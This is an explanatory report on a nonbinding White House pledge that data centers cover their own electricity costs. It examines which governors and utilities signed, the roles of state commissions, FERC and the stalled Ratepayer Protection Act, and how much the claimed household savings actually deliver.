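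Batteries only store electricity, so other plants still have to supply the campus. Green Chile will pay toward fuel and purchased power through a surcharge that DTE's other customers also pay. If the extra power costs more than DTE's existing supply, the surcharge could rise for everyone. DTE calculated that its other customers would still see a net benefit of about $300 million, because the campus will help pay for existing plants and wires. The contracts predate the pledge, but Oracle has since promised to bring or buy enough new generation for its data centers, a commitment the batteries alone do not meet.

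## Which governors signed, and what could they add?

Twenty-three governors, all Republicans, had signed the pledge by July 23, 2026. Governors can sign laws on data center costs and bargain with the companies that want to build, and in many states they can appoint utility commissioners. But they do not set electricity prices themselves, and in nine of the 23 states voters elect the utility commission.

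### The 23 signers

The White House's signed copy of the pledge lists each governor's name and state. The table groups the governors by how their states chose utility commissioners as of 2025, because a governor who appoints the commissioners has more influence over rates.

| Who chooses the commissioners | Governors who signed |
|---|---|
| The governor, usually with the state senate's approval | Mike Dunleavy (Alaska), Sarah Sanders (Arkansas), Brad Little (Idaho), Mike Braun (Indiana), Kim Reynolds (Iowa), Mike Kehoe (Missouri), Joe Lombardo (Nevada), Mike DeWine (Ohio), Greg Abbott (Texas), Spencer Cox (Utah), Patrick Morrisey (West Virginia), Mark Gordon (Wyoming) |
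| Voters | Kay Ivey (Alabama), Brian Kemp (Georgia), Jeff Landry (Louisiana), Tate Reeves (Mississippi), Greg Gianforte (Montana), Jim Pillen (Nebraska), Kelly Armstrong (North Dakota), Kevin Stitt (Oklahoma), Larry Rhoden (South Dakota) |
| The legislature | Henry McMaster (South Carolina) |
| The governor and legislative leaders | Bill Lee (Tennessee) |

Three of the 26 Republican governors did not sign the pledge: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont. States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026) reported that they "declined to sign", which implies that the White House had asked them. Straight Arrow News' *Trump expanding pledge to keep AI data centers from costing Americans more* reported only that they had not signed. Neither outlet gave a reason.

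DeSantis may have felt he had already gone further than the pledge. In May he signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses, as Boak and Daly reported. Scott vetoed a data center bill the same month, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Governor Scott Vetoes Bill Protecting Vermonters from Unchecked Data Center Development* (2026). The pledge would have put no restrictions on data centers in Vermont, so the veto does not explain why he stayed out of it.

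Like many of the utilities, the governors who signed mostly described a promise made by someone else. Landry said the pledge "demands that tech companies cover cost of power generation and infrastructure". The Nebraska Governor's Office's *Gov. Pillen Joins White House Roundtable to Highlight Ratepayer Protections* described an obligation on developers. The Idaho Governor's Office's *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House* (2026), however, listed governors among the participants, who "commit to ensuring" that existing customers do not pay to power new data centers. That is a stronger promise than the addendum, which requires governors to do only what is possible in their position.

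The White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) quotes five of the governors. None of them announced a bill, an appointment or an executive order.

### Were Democratic governors invited?

Spokespeople for Democratic governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland told NOTUS that the White House had not invited either governor to sign. Other Democratic governors also said it had not contacted them, according to *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026).

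The White House does not appear to have answered them. The closest it came was its earlier statement that more stakeholders wanted to sign, which Plautz and colleagues also reported. That statement suggests that signers came forward on their own, but it does not show which governors the White House had approached.

The Democrats' account is probably right. If the White House had invited everyone, some of the 24 Democratic governors would probably have signed, since eight of them or their predecessors had signed a similar agreement with the same administration in January. Tomich and Plautz (2026), in *Trump's data center pledge echoes efforts by Dem governors*, also described the two sides as converging on the idea that data centers should pay their own way. Still, some Democrats might have refused to appear at a Trump event less than four months before the midterm elections.

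New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was arguing with Trump that month over a separate issue, the one-year pause she had just ordered on data centers that seek 50 megawatts or more. Trump called it a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue to other states. Hochul replied that New York needed rules first and that companies would return "on our terms", according to WSKG's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). She does not seem to have said whether the White House invited her to sign the pledge.

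Hochul's position on costs is close to the pledge. Bloomberg Government's *Governors Target High Energy Costs, Tout Affordability Efforts* quoted her as saying that data centers in New York would "have to pay their fair share for the power they use" and should produce their own power. The disagreement is over whether data centers should be allowed to build before the rules are in place. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, cited the pledge as one reason a pause was unnecessary. At least 30 large data centers were in development in the state, and a state legislator told WSKG that together they could use as much power as New York City.

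### The January 2026 agreement on PJM

Six months before the July event, governors signed a more detailed document, the Statement of Principles Regarding PJM, dated January 15, 2026. Governors from all 13 states in PJM, the regional grid operator, signed it with the secretaries of energy and the interior, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. Eight of the governors were Democrats and five were Republicans. Shapiro, Moore and Glenn Youngkin, then the Republican governor of Virginia, joined the two secretaries to announce it at an event in the White House complex (CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill*).

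The signers asked PJM to do six things:

- Hold a special "backstop" auction by September 2026, with 15-year price guarantees for new power plants.
- Charge the cost of those plants to the suppliers whose new data centers had neither obtained their own capacity nor agreed to use less power in a shortage.
- Keep the existing limits on capacity prices for two more auctions.
- Count a new data center in demand forecasts only if it had made a real commitment, such as a signed electricity contract or collateral.
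- Finish the grid studies for new power plants within 150 days.
- Reform the capacity market in time for the May 2027 auction.

The second request works only if the governors act, because state rules determine how electricity suppliers pass PJM's charges to customers. Suppose a utility's share of the cost of the backstop plants is $100 million a year, and its one million households use 40% of its electricity. If the utility spreads the cost evenly over all its sales, each household pays $40 a year for plants that PJM bought because of data centers. If the state commission puts data centers in a separate class and assigns them the whole $100 million, households pay nothing for those plants.

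The governors therefore made their own promise. According to the text published by the Department of Energy (2026), they agreed to "use all available authorities" to ensure that their commissions design rate classes that charge this cost to new data centers, except those that bring their own capacity or accept cuts. The promise covers only backstop plants, not ordinary capacity auctions or transmission lines. But it is far more precise than the July addendum because it specifies the commissions, the cost and the customers who should pay.

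Neither document is binding, although the EPA described the January agreement as "requiring data centers to pay" for generation built on their behalf.

PJM has done some of what the signers asked. It agreed to extend the price cap, States Newsroom reported, and its July auction cleared at that cap. The cap came from a legal complaint that Shapiro's administration brought against PJM in 2024, perhaps the clearest case of a governor affecting electricity prices across the region. Shapiro's office estimates that the cap will save customers $45 billion over four years. PJM's board has warned that a cap can weaken the price signals that attract new plants, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026).

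PJM now plans to hold the backstop auction in March 2027, six months after the date in the January statement. On the day of the July event, White House spokeswoman Taylor Rogers said PJM had failed to implement the principles and urged "PJM and its member companies" to do so "before it is too late". Those member companies include AEP, Dominion and PPL, which the White House praised that same day for signing the pledge.

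PJM has put some of the responsibility back on the states. In a February letter to Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and former Governor Phil Murphy of New Jersey, PJM (2026) noted that it has no authority over how wholesale costs are divided among households, factories and other customer groups. It also noted that governors were inviting data centers for their economic benefits while struggling with the resulting price increases.

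The governors of only four of the 13 PJM states signed the July pledge: Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia. The states whose governors did not sign include Virginia, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Illinois and New Jersey. PJM is the region where data centers have most visibly affected wholesale prices. Households there have a better claim under the January statement, which the governors of all 13 states signed.

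### What a governor can do about rates

In most states, a governor can choose the commissioners who set electricity prices but cannot tell them how to decide a case. Commissioners have to base their decisions on the evidence and the law, and a court can overturn a decision that isn't. States Newsroom wrote that some governors "manage" these commissions, which overstates their control.

Changing a commission through appointments also takes time. Ohio's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, so the governor normally fills one seat a year and would need three years to replace a majority. A governor can still choose commissioners who favor strict terms for data centers, and in some states can direct an executive agency or consumer advocate to argue for those terms in a rate case.

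Governors have much less influence where voters elect the commission. The ten states that did so as of 2025 are the nine in the table, whose governors signed, and Arizona, whose Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, did not. In November 2025, Georgia's voters replaced two Republican commissioners with Democrats after a campaign largely about power bills, and Kemp's signature does not bind the commissioners they elected. Nebraska's elected commission does not set electricity prices, because public power districts, cities and cooperatives supply the state's homes and set their own rates. In Tennessee, most households buy power from local suppliers whose retail prices TVA approves, and the president, not the governor, nominates TVA's board.

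Legislation is a governor's strongest tool, because a law can direct both utilities and commissioners. Some governors who did not sign the pledge have used it recently, including DeSantis and New Jersey's Mikie Sherrill. Sherrill signed three bills in July, including one that creates a separate rate-setting process for data centers, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), an advocacy press release. Missouri, one of the signers' states, already had a law on the subject, and its leaders presented the pledge as confirmation that they had been right. Governors can also block legislation, as Scott did when he vetoed the Vermont bill, which had passed the state senate 26–3.

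Governors also negotiate with companies that want to build, and could ask for protective electricity terms in return for tax breaks, state land or quick permits. A governor who signs has in effect agreed to take part in the rate negotiations described in the pledge's third commitment. At the July event, Landry said that Louisiana's deal with Meta would save the state $2.6 billion and that local tax revenue had paid for five-figure teacher bonuses. The bonuses benefit teachers but do not reduce electricity bills, and the savings figure is hard to assess without the calculation behind it.

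Competition between states weakens a governor's bargaining position. Trump told the governors and executives at the event that if they turned the money down, "somebody else is going to take it". A governor who insists on a high minimum charge may lose the project to a neighboring state that doesn't. In principle, 23 governors could avoid this by demanding the same terms, but the addendum contains no common terms, so each can still offer a better deal than the others.

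Jeff Dennis, who heads the Electricity Customer Alliance, was more optimistic. He told NOTUS that adding governors and utilities makes "a meaningful difference" because it could drive progress at the institutions with authority to enforce the pledge's terms. He also said utilities disagree about whether data centers should be able to buy their own power directly. A governor could help settle that by proposing a law that allows it, which would make the pledge's first commitment easier to carry out.

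Any such help may be short-lived. At least eight of the 23 governors, including Kemp and DeWine, were due to leave office by January 2027 because of term limits or a decision not to run again. The White House counts "states" among the signers, but nothing in the addendum commits a governor's successor. The January agreement had the same problem. Youngkin and Murphy both left office within a week of its date, and their successors, both Democrats, had not agreed to it.

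### Where utilities and governors overlap

A household may have a promise from its utility, its governor, both or neither. The table matches some of the utilities on the White House's November list with the governors of the states they serve.

| Case | Utility | States whose governor signed | States whose governor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signed | Georgia Power | Georgia | None |
| Only the utility signed | PG&E | None | California |
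| Only the utility signed | DTE Energy, Consumers Energy | None | Michigan |
| Only the utility signed | Public Service Enterprise Group | None | New Jersey |
| Utility serves both kinds of state | AEP | Arkansas, Indiana, Louisiana, Ohio, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Texas, West Virginia | Kentucky, Michigan, Virginia |
| Utility serves both kinds of state | Duke Energy | Indiana, Ohio, South Carolina | Florida, Kentucky, North Carolina |

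A Georgia Power customer can cite both promises, but an elected commission that made neither promise will decide. The governors of California, Michigan and New Jersey did not sign, but they appoint their states' utility commissioners, so they have more direct influence over rates than Kemp does. Michigan's commission has already made DTE's shareholders responsible for any unpaid costs of serving the Saline Township campus. For customers in these three states, it probably makes little practical difference that their governor did not sign.

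Customers of multistate utilities depend on decisions in more than one state. Indiana Michigan Power, an AEP subsidiary, signed the pledge for all its customers. Indiana Governor Braun also signed, but Michigan's governor did not, and each state's commission approves its own rates. If the utility builds a plant to serve data centers in Indiana, Braun's signature does not protect its Michigan customers, who need Michigan's commission to keep the cost out of their rates.

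A governor can use a utility's promise without signing the pledge. North Carolina's Democratic governor, Josh Stein, did not sign, but on the day Duke did, he and the state's attorney general said they would hold the company to its promise. Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed, but the city-owned utilities in Austin and San Antonio did not. Abbott appoints the state utility commission, but those cities set their residents' electricity rates, so his promise offers them little.

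### The missing state legislators

The administration said in July that legislators had also joined the pledge. The EPA mentioned them, and Rogers told reporters that Trump was expanding the pledge to "governors, legislators, developers, and power providers". The White House has not published the names of any state legislators who signed, either on the signed copy or on its web page.

Some state legislators may have signed separately, or the White House may have dropped that part of the plan before the event. The administration may also have meant supporters in Congress. Senator Rick Scott of Florida, for example, said he and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas had backed the pledge in April, but neither is a state legislator.

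Legislators' signatures could have mattered more than some of the governors', because legislators write the laws that govern how commissions treat data centers. In South Carolina and Virginia, they also elect the commissioners. But without the legislators' names, voters cannot check whether one who supposedly joined the pledge later voted for a bill to carry it out.

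## Can anyone make a utility keep the pledge?

The pledge is nonbinding, so no agency can fine a utility for breaking it. However, state commissions can legally require investor-owned utilities to meet many of the same obligations. Most cooperatives and public power utilities answer mainly to their own boards or councils. Federal regulators control part of the cost of transmission and wholesale power.

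A customer who sued a utility over the pledge would probably lose. A contract normally requires an exchange, and the utilities received nothing specific for signing. The addendum calls only for what is possible in each signer's position, so a court would have no price or date to enforce. A state attorney general might argue that a utility deceived customers by advertising its signature while doing the opposite of what it pledged, but would have to show that the utility had made no real effort.

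The White House can criticize a signer or remove it from the list. It has direct power over only one large utility, TVA, because the president nominates its board members and can remove them, as Trump did with several in 2025.

### What a state commission can do

The pledge is not part of state law, so a state commission cannot punish an investor-owned utility for breaking it. But the commission settles much the same issue in every rate case, when it decides how much each group of customers pays.

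If a utility has spent $300 million on a plant and lines for a data center and asks to collect $33 million a year for them from all its customers, the commission can assign the $33 million to data centers instead. It can also bar the utility from collecting part of the money from anyone if it finds that the utility built more than it reasonably needed, in which case shareholders take the loss. They can lose much more this way than through a fine. Ohio law, for example, allows penalties of up to $10,000 a day for a violation, or $3.65 million a year.

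A commission can also write a utility's promise into an order. Michigan's commission did this when it made DTE responsible for any unpaid costs of serving the Saline Township campus. If DTE tried to charge households for those costs, it would violate the order, and the commission could stop it.

SAFE said the July expansion included "state regulators", but no commission is on the White House's list. Commissioners have good reason to stay off it, because if they had promised the White House a particular result, the losing side could argue on appeal that they had made up their minds in advance.

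### Cooperatives and public power utilities

Cooperatives make up 207 of the 327 entries on the November list, or 63%. In most states the commission does not set their prices, and the board that signed the pledge usually also decides whether the cooperative has kept it. Arizona and Kentucky are among the exceptions, so six Arizona cooperatives needed their state commission's approval for new rules on large customers.

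Members of a cooperative can vote out its board, but turnout in these elections is often low, and a member may not find out what a data center pays. Customers of a public power utility are usually somewhat better placed. They can complain to a city council or an elected board, and open-records laws generally apply to public bodies but not to cooperatives. However, many of these laws let a utility keep a customer's contract confidential.

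Cooperatives have no outside shareholders who profit from building, so they have less reason than investor-owned utilities to favor large projects. But they also have no one besides their members to absorb a loss. Suppose a cooperative with 20,000 members borrows $40 million to connect a data center, and the data center closes with $30 million still unpaid. A commission could make an investor-owned utility's shareholders cover some of that. The cooperative's members are its owners, so they would have to cover the whole amount, or $1,500 each, unless the contract or collateral covers it. A regulator's later decision therefore protects a cooperative's members much less than a good contract signed before construction.

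### Federal regulators

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and the states regulate retail sales and local distribution. FERC can therefore decide how much of a transmission line's cost a utility must pay, but not whether the utility collects the money from households or data centers. Most cooperatives and all public power utilities are outside FERC's ordinary authority over rates.

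In October 2025 the Department of Energy tried to give FERC a larger role. According to the law firm White & Case, the department asked FERC to write rules for connecting facilities of 20 megawatts (MW) or more. It also asserted that FERC has jurisdiction when these facilities connect directly to the interstate transmission system.

FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. FERC announced that each had 60 days to justify its rules for large electricity users or propose changes. The orders covered five subjects, including how to prevent cost shifting and make transmission costs more transparent. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site.

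The orders did not change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted. But FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

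PJM had meanwhile proposed a plan similar to the pledge's first commitment. It would have let PJM cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, including the "bring your own new capacity" rules, because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The decision shows how hard it is to turn the pledge into a federal rule, because a grid operator that requires technology companies to bring their own supply, rather than letting them volunteer, may be taking over a state's job.

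The grid operators filed new proposals in November. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A faster review could help new plants open in time for the data centers they are meant to supply, but it does not determine who pays for the plants.

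FERC also rules on individual tariffs and agreements for connecting large loads. It says it has accepted many and rejected those that exceeded its jurisdiction or "failed to reasonably allocate costs", according to Power Magazine. FERC cited cases involving Commonwealth Edison, Tri-State and Duke Energy Carolinas as precedents. Tri-State and the parent companies of the other two are on the November list, so some signers already face binding federal decisions about these costs.

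The June orders do not cover much of the South, the region with the most signers. Southern Company, TVA, Duke's Carolina utilities and NextEra's Florida utility do not belong to any of the six grid operators. Texas's main grid is also largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Households in these places depend almost entirely on state or local decisions.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), a bill in Congress, is easily confused with the pledge but would not make it binding. A utility would have the same duties under the bill whether or not it had signed the pledge. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the bill on June 18, the same day as FERC's orders (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Ratepayer Protection Act*).

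The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, known as PURPA. That law contains a list of federal standards for utilities that states must consider but need not adopt. H.R. 9340 would add one for data centers. A June 30 committee draft, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), has these main terms:

- A utility's rates for a large data center must be designed to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it, even if the data center ends its contract or stops buying power.
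- The utility must obtain financial guarantees or contributions from the data center before it builds.
- The standard covers data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site, and only those that request or sign a contract after the bill becomes law.

Incremental cost means the extra cost that a particular customer causes. If a utility spends $600 million on equipment it would not otherwise have needed, the data center owes the full $600 million. This standard is stricter than most tariffs that signers now use, which can leave part of the cost unpaid if a data center uses less power than it reserved or leaves early. The standard does not cover data centers' effect on wholesale prices.

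Under the draft, each state commission would have to start considering the standard within one year and decide within two. PURPA requires a public hearing and a written decision, but a commission can still decline to adopt the standard. The requirement is this weak for a legal reason. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld PURPA, partly because the law only required states to consider the federal standards.

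The same duty would apply to utilities whose rates the state does not set, which PURPA calls "nonregulated." A cooperative's board, for example, would have to hold a hearing on data center costs and explain its decision to members. But PURPA covers only utilities with retail sales above 500 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what 40,000 to 50,000 homes use, which leaves out many small cooperatives.

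The draft would also exempt any state that already has a comparable standard, has held a proceeding on one, or has had a legislative vote on one, apparently even if the legislature voted no. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, concluded that the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way as states adopt large-load tariffs, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

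Supporters often described the bill as if it were a mandate. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it "ensures" that data center companies pay for the electricity and infrastructure they need (*Chairman Guthrie Blasts Senate Democrats for Failing to Protect Americans*). His committee's summary in July more accurately said that state commissions would have to "consider" a strategy to ensure this (*Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026).

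### How the bill stalled in the Senate

The committee approved the bill 52–0 on July 21, two days before the White House announced the new signers. Just before the vote, committee leaders had narrowed the bill to data centers. According to *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026), earlier language could have applied to any project with peak demand of 100 MW or more, such as a large factory. Google and Microsoft, which had both signed the pledge, backed the bill.

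The data center industry opposed the late changes, as Davidson reported the next day in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). Technology companies have argued that regulators should treat data centers like other large users. They have a point, since a steel mill that needs a new power plant can shift costs in the same way. But data centers account for most of the expected growth, and Ohio's commission found that they pose distinct risks.

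The House passed the bill 417–3 on September 16. The next day, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who had introduced a companion bill, asked the Senate to pass it quickly, but an objection blocked the request (Roll Call, 2026, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*). On September 30, a motion to take up the bill failed 57–43, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted for the motion: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock (Roll Call, 2026, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*).

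That vote left the bill stalled. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the House bill "toothless". He wanted a law that requires data centers to cover their own costs. Democrats have proposed one, the GRID Savings Act, which would make large data centers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Republican leader John Thune accused Democrats of blocking the House bill to deny his party a win before the election.

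Both sides had a reasonable argument. The bill would have cost households nothing and might have pushed slow commissions to hold hearings, but it would not have guaranteed anyone lower electricity costs. Husted exaggerated when he told the Senate it was the only way to lower electricity prices, because states can act without Congress and many already have.

### State rules that do bind

Missouri's governor and its two largest investor-owned electric utilities, Ameren and Evergy, have signed the pledge, which makes the state's Senate Bill 4 a useful comparison. The law, enacted in 2025, requires investor-owned utilities to file special rates for very large customers. These rates must reflect those customers' share of the costs and keep unreasonable costs out of other customers' bills. Oregon's 2025 POWER Act requires the state's commission to put large data centers in a separate class.

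| Measure | Duty | Size threshold | If a utility does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Signers apply its principles as far as their positions allow | None | No penalty |
| H.R. 9340, June 30 draft | Commissions and self-governing utilities consider a full-cost standard | 100 MW | Applies only if a state or utility adopts the standard |
| Missouri SB 4 | Investor-owned utilities file rates that make large users pay their share | 100 MW, or 50 MW for smaller utilities | The commission can reject the rates or refuse to let the utility recover costs |
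| Oregon POWER Act | Data centers get a separate class and contracts of at least ten years | More than 20 MW | The commission can reject the rates or refuse to let the utility recover costs |
| AEP Ohio's tariff | AEP Ohio bills data centers on published terms | More than 25 MW | The commission can order compliance and impose fines |

The pledge has the widest scope because it has no size threshold and also covers cooperatives and public power. A utility that signed it has promised to protect its other customers from the costs of even a 15 MW data center, which falls below every threshold in the table. The state measures are narrower, but a commission can enforce them.

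Supporters of Missouri's SB 4 said the pledge complements the law rather than replacing it, according to The Missouri Times. For Ameren and Evergy, that means the pledge adds little to what state law already requires for the largest customers. The supporters' statement left out that SB 4 also lets utilities start charging customers for new gas plants during construction, which could hurt households.

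Florida's law of May 2026 is also binding. NextEra, which owns the state's largest electric utility, signed the pledge. If the law keeps data center costs off other customers' bills, as Governor Ron DeSantis said it would, it protects the utility's customers more than the pledge does.

### After the November elections

The November 2026 elections did not change any commission's legal powers, but they put commissioners under much more pressure over bills. Utility Dive's *Election fallout* (2026) described the results as an "electoral earthquake". A few days after the vote, Ann Rendahl, president of the state regulators' association, told its annual conference that newly elected leaders and customers were "questioning our foundational regulatory approaches".

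Arizona commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson said regulators had talked for years about making growth pay for growth, and that customers were now asking for proof. The pledge does not require utilities to provide it, but a commission could order the utilities it regulates, whether or not they signed, to report what data centers pay.

In the ten states where voters elect the commission, an election can directly change who decides a rate case, as Georgia's did in 2025. In other states, elections usually take longer to affect rate cases. Rate cases in 2027 will be a better test of what the elections changed than regulators' statements in November.

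Tougher rules in one state can also send data centers to another. PPL, which signed the pledge in July, expects about 50 gigawatts of potential demand growth in Kentucky and Pennsylvania, mostly from data centers. Its chief executive, Vincent Sorgi, suggested that restrictions in other regions could send many more projects to those two states. PPL has proposed a new gas plant in Kentucky, where the commission will have a chance to decide how much of the cost households should pay.

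### Is a public promise any use in a rate case?

Critics have good reason to call the pledge symbolic. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy complains that a signer can carry on as it would have anyway, and legally that is correct. The pledge could even weaken protection if companies cite it as a reason not to pass binding rules, much as NetChoice did when it opposed New York's pause on large data centers.

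SAFE, however, said the utilities' signatures make the promise more realistic, and Perkins Coie expected regulators and companies to treat the pledge as a benchmark. Some early evidence for this view comes from North Carolina, where the attorney general used Duke's signature to press for an enforceable commitment. FERC has listed the March pledge among the federal initiatives it is following, according to Power Magazine, though that is much weaker than basing a decision on it.

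The pledge is probably most useful when a utility that signed it requests rates that conflict with it. In a contested rate case, a lawyer for households can ask the utility's sworn witness which costs in the filing come from data centers and who would pay them. If the witness says households would, the lawyer can ask how that fits with the pledge, a question that wouldn't apply to a utility that hadn't signed.

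The commission would still need a cost study to decide the case, and it could rule for the utility if the evidence supported the request. But utilities depend on the same commissioners for years, so they have reason to avoid looking dishonest to them. The pledge therefore has some force where there are open hearings and a well-funded consumer advocate, but much less where a commission approves a confidential contract without a hearing or a cooperative's board decides for itself.

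## What have the signatories done for household bills so far?

By early December 2026, households had received little of the savings that the White House credits to the pledge. Georgia Power was holding its base rates steady, and Entergy said data center revenue had spared its Mississippi customers an increase of $4.87 a month. Most of the other savings are projections for later years. The deals behind them with known dates were made before the utilities signed the pledge, so signing it cannot have caused those deals.

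### The White House's examples

On July 23, the White House published seven examples of how the pledge was "already delivering real relief". Six involve utilities. The seventh is Crusoe's on-site power plant in Texas, and the White House made no claim about household bills in that example.

| Utility and its data center customers | Benefit claimed | Period | Who calculated it | Date of the deal |
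|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTE, with Oracle and Google | "Billions" | Through 2045 | DTE | Oracle, late 2025; Google, by June 2026 |
| NiSource, with Amazon and Alphabet | At least $1.4 billion | 15 years | NiSource | Amazon, November 2025; Alphabet, April 2026 |
| Southern Company, through Georgia Power | More than $1.7 billion and a rate freeze | Apparently 2029–2031 for the savings | Georgia Power and commission staff | July and December 2025 |
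| Entergy Mississippi, with Amazon | About $2 billion | 20 years | Entergy | From 2024 |
| Entergy Louisiana, with Meta | Meta pays all connection costs | Not given | No sum given | Approved August 2025 |
| Alliant, with QTS and others | Developers pay all their costs; a rate freeze | Five years for the freeze | No sum given | Not given |

The pledge could still have influenced some of these deals, because the technology companies signed it in March. NiSource announced its agreement with Alphabet, Google's parent company, six weeks after Google signed. But the agreement used a structure NiSource had already set up for Amazon, and contracts of this size usually take months to negotiate.

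The Wisconsin example is the hardest to assess. The White House said that Alliant's data center customers cover all of their energy and infrastructure costs while "supporting a five-year rate freeze", but it gave no dollar amount or date. A freeze can save households money or postpone costs until it ends.

### DTE's "billions" in Michigan

DTE's wording is more careful than the White House's. According to DTE Energy's *Protecting Customers, Powering the Future*, the Oracle and Google contracts will "contribute billions to improving DTE's electric system through 2045". That money lowers bills only to the extent that DTE would otherwise have charged its other customers for the same improvements.

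The published figures for Oracle are also hard to reconcile. In December 2025, the Michigan Public Service Commission cited a net benefit of $300 million without giving a period, but a DTE Energy fact sheet lists the contribution as about $300 million a year. At that rate, the total for the 17 full years from 2028 through 2044 would be $5.1 billion, which fits the claim of "billions". If $300 million is the total for those years, the benefit averages less than $18 million a year.

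The commission agreed that other customers would benefit but did not settle who would pay some of the costs. Michigan sets targets for renewable energy and energy savings, and a very large new customer makes them more expensive to meet. The commission ordered DTE to study how to keep that extra expense from falling unfairly on other customers.

Critics could not check DTE's calculation. Earthjustice complained in *Advocates Disappointed by Michigan PSC Decision to Fast-Track Opaque DTE Deal* that DTE had redacted much of its application and that the quick approval had shut out the public.

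The Google contracts were even less settled when the White House cited them. In June, Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel told the commission that the terms for the one-gigawatt data center did not adequately protect other customers, according to her office's *AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal* (2026). The commission appears to have approved the contracts only in the autumn, after the White House had counted the savings. On October 30, Nessel asked the commission to impose stronger protections or reject the deal, according to Law360's *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval*.

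### What NiSource's $1.4 billion means for a household

NiSource owns NIPSCO, the electric utility for much of northern Indiana, and GenCo, the affiliate that supplies NIPSCO with power for data centers. The data centers pay to use NIPSCO's existing system, and that money funds credits on other customers' bills.

The White House's figure of $1.4 billion over 15 years comes to about $93 million a year. NiSource has 500,000 electric customers (NiSource, 2026), so the average is about $187 per customer per year, or nearly $16 a month.

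A typical household would get less than that. In April, when NiSource put the total at $1.25 billion, it estimated the residential saving at $90 to $115 a year. Scaled up to $1.4 billion, that would be $101 to $129 a year, or roughly $8 to $11 a month. Businesses probably account for the difference, since they use more electricity and would receive larger credits.

These credits would offset less than half of NIPSCO's 2025 rate increase, which the company said would add about $23 a month to the average residential bill, phased in from July 2025. Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, told Utility Dive in November 2025 that NIPSCO had raised monthly bills by $77 in two years for customers using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and that its bills were the highest in the state.

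The projected total has grown as NiSource has signed more customers:

- In November 2025 it projected about $1 billion from Amazon alone.
- The April 2026 agreement with Alphabet and an expanded one with Amazon raised that to $1.25 billion.
- In June, when Indiana's commission approved the Amazon contract, NiSource put the figure at $1.4 billion.
- By late October it was $1.75 billion, including a new agreement with Microsoft, according to EconoTimes' *NiSource Proposes $57.5 Million NIPSCO Customer Savings Plan* (2026).

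Of these, only the Microsoft agreement seems to have come after NiSource signed the pledge, and it extends an existing model. NiSource (2026) said in August that signing meant "formalizing principles that have guided GenCo since its creation".

Indiana's commission approved that model in September 2025. It cautioned in its order that "the model's effectiveness will depend on future special contracts", as Yussman (2026) noted in an article for FactSet, a financial data company. A settlement quoted by S&P Global gives customers some protection by barring NIPSCO from agreeing to buy GenCo's power until it has a signed contract with a very large customer. But the 2025 version of the Amazon contract let the company cut its capacity by 1,200 megawatts, half the planned total, if it decided by March 2029. That cut would probably reduce the credits.

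On October 28, NiSource proposed $57.5 million in savings for NIPSCO's customers, including a credit of about $5 a month for 18 months, or $90 in total, for a typical household. The credits need the commission's approval and would start about a month later.

### Georgia's freeze and its savings from 2029

Georgia's Public Service Commission approved a three-year freeze on Georgia Power's base rates in July 2025, a year before the utility signed the pledge. The freeze lasts through 2028, according to the commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), not through 2029 as the White House says.

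The freeze covers the cost of plants and wires but not fuel or storm repairs. It also doesn't settle who will pay for new generation from 2029. AJC (2025), the Atlanta newspaper, reported that Georgia Power would either absorb that cost or seek to pass it on to customers.

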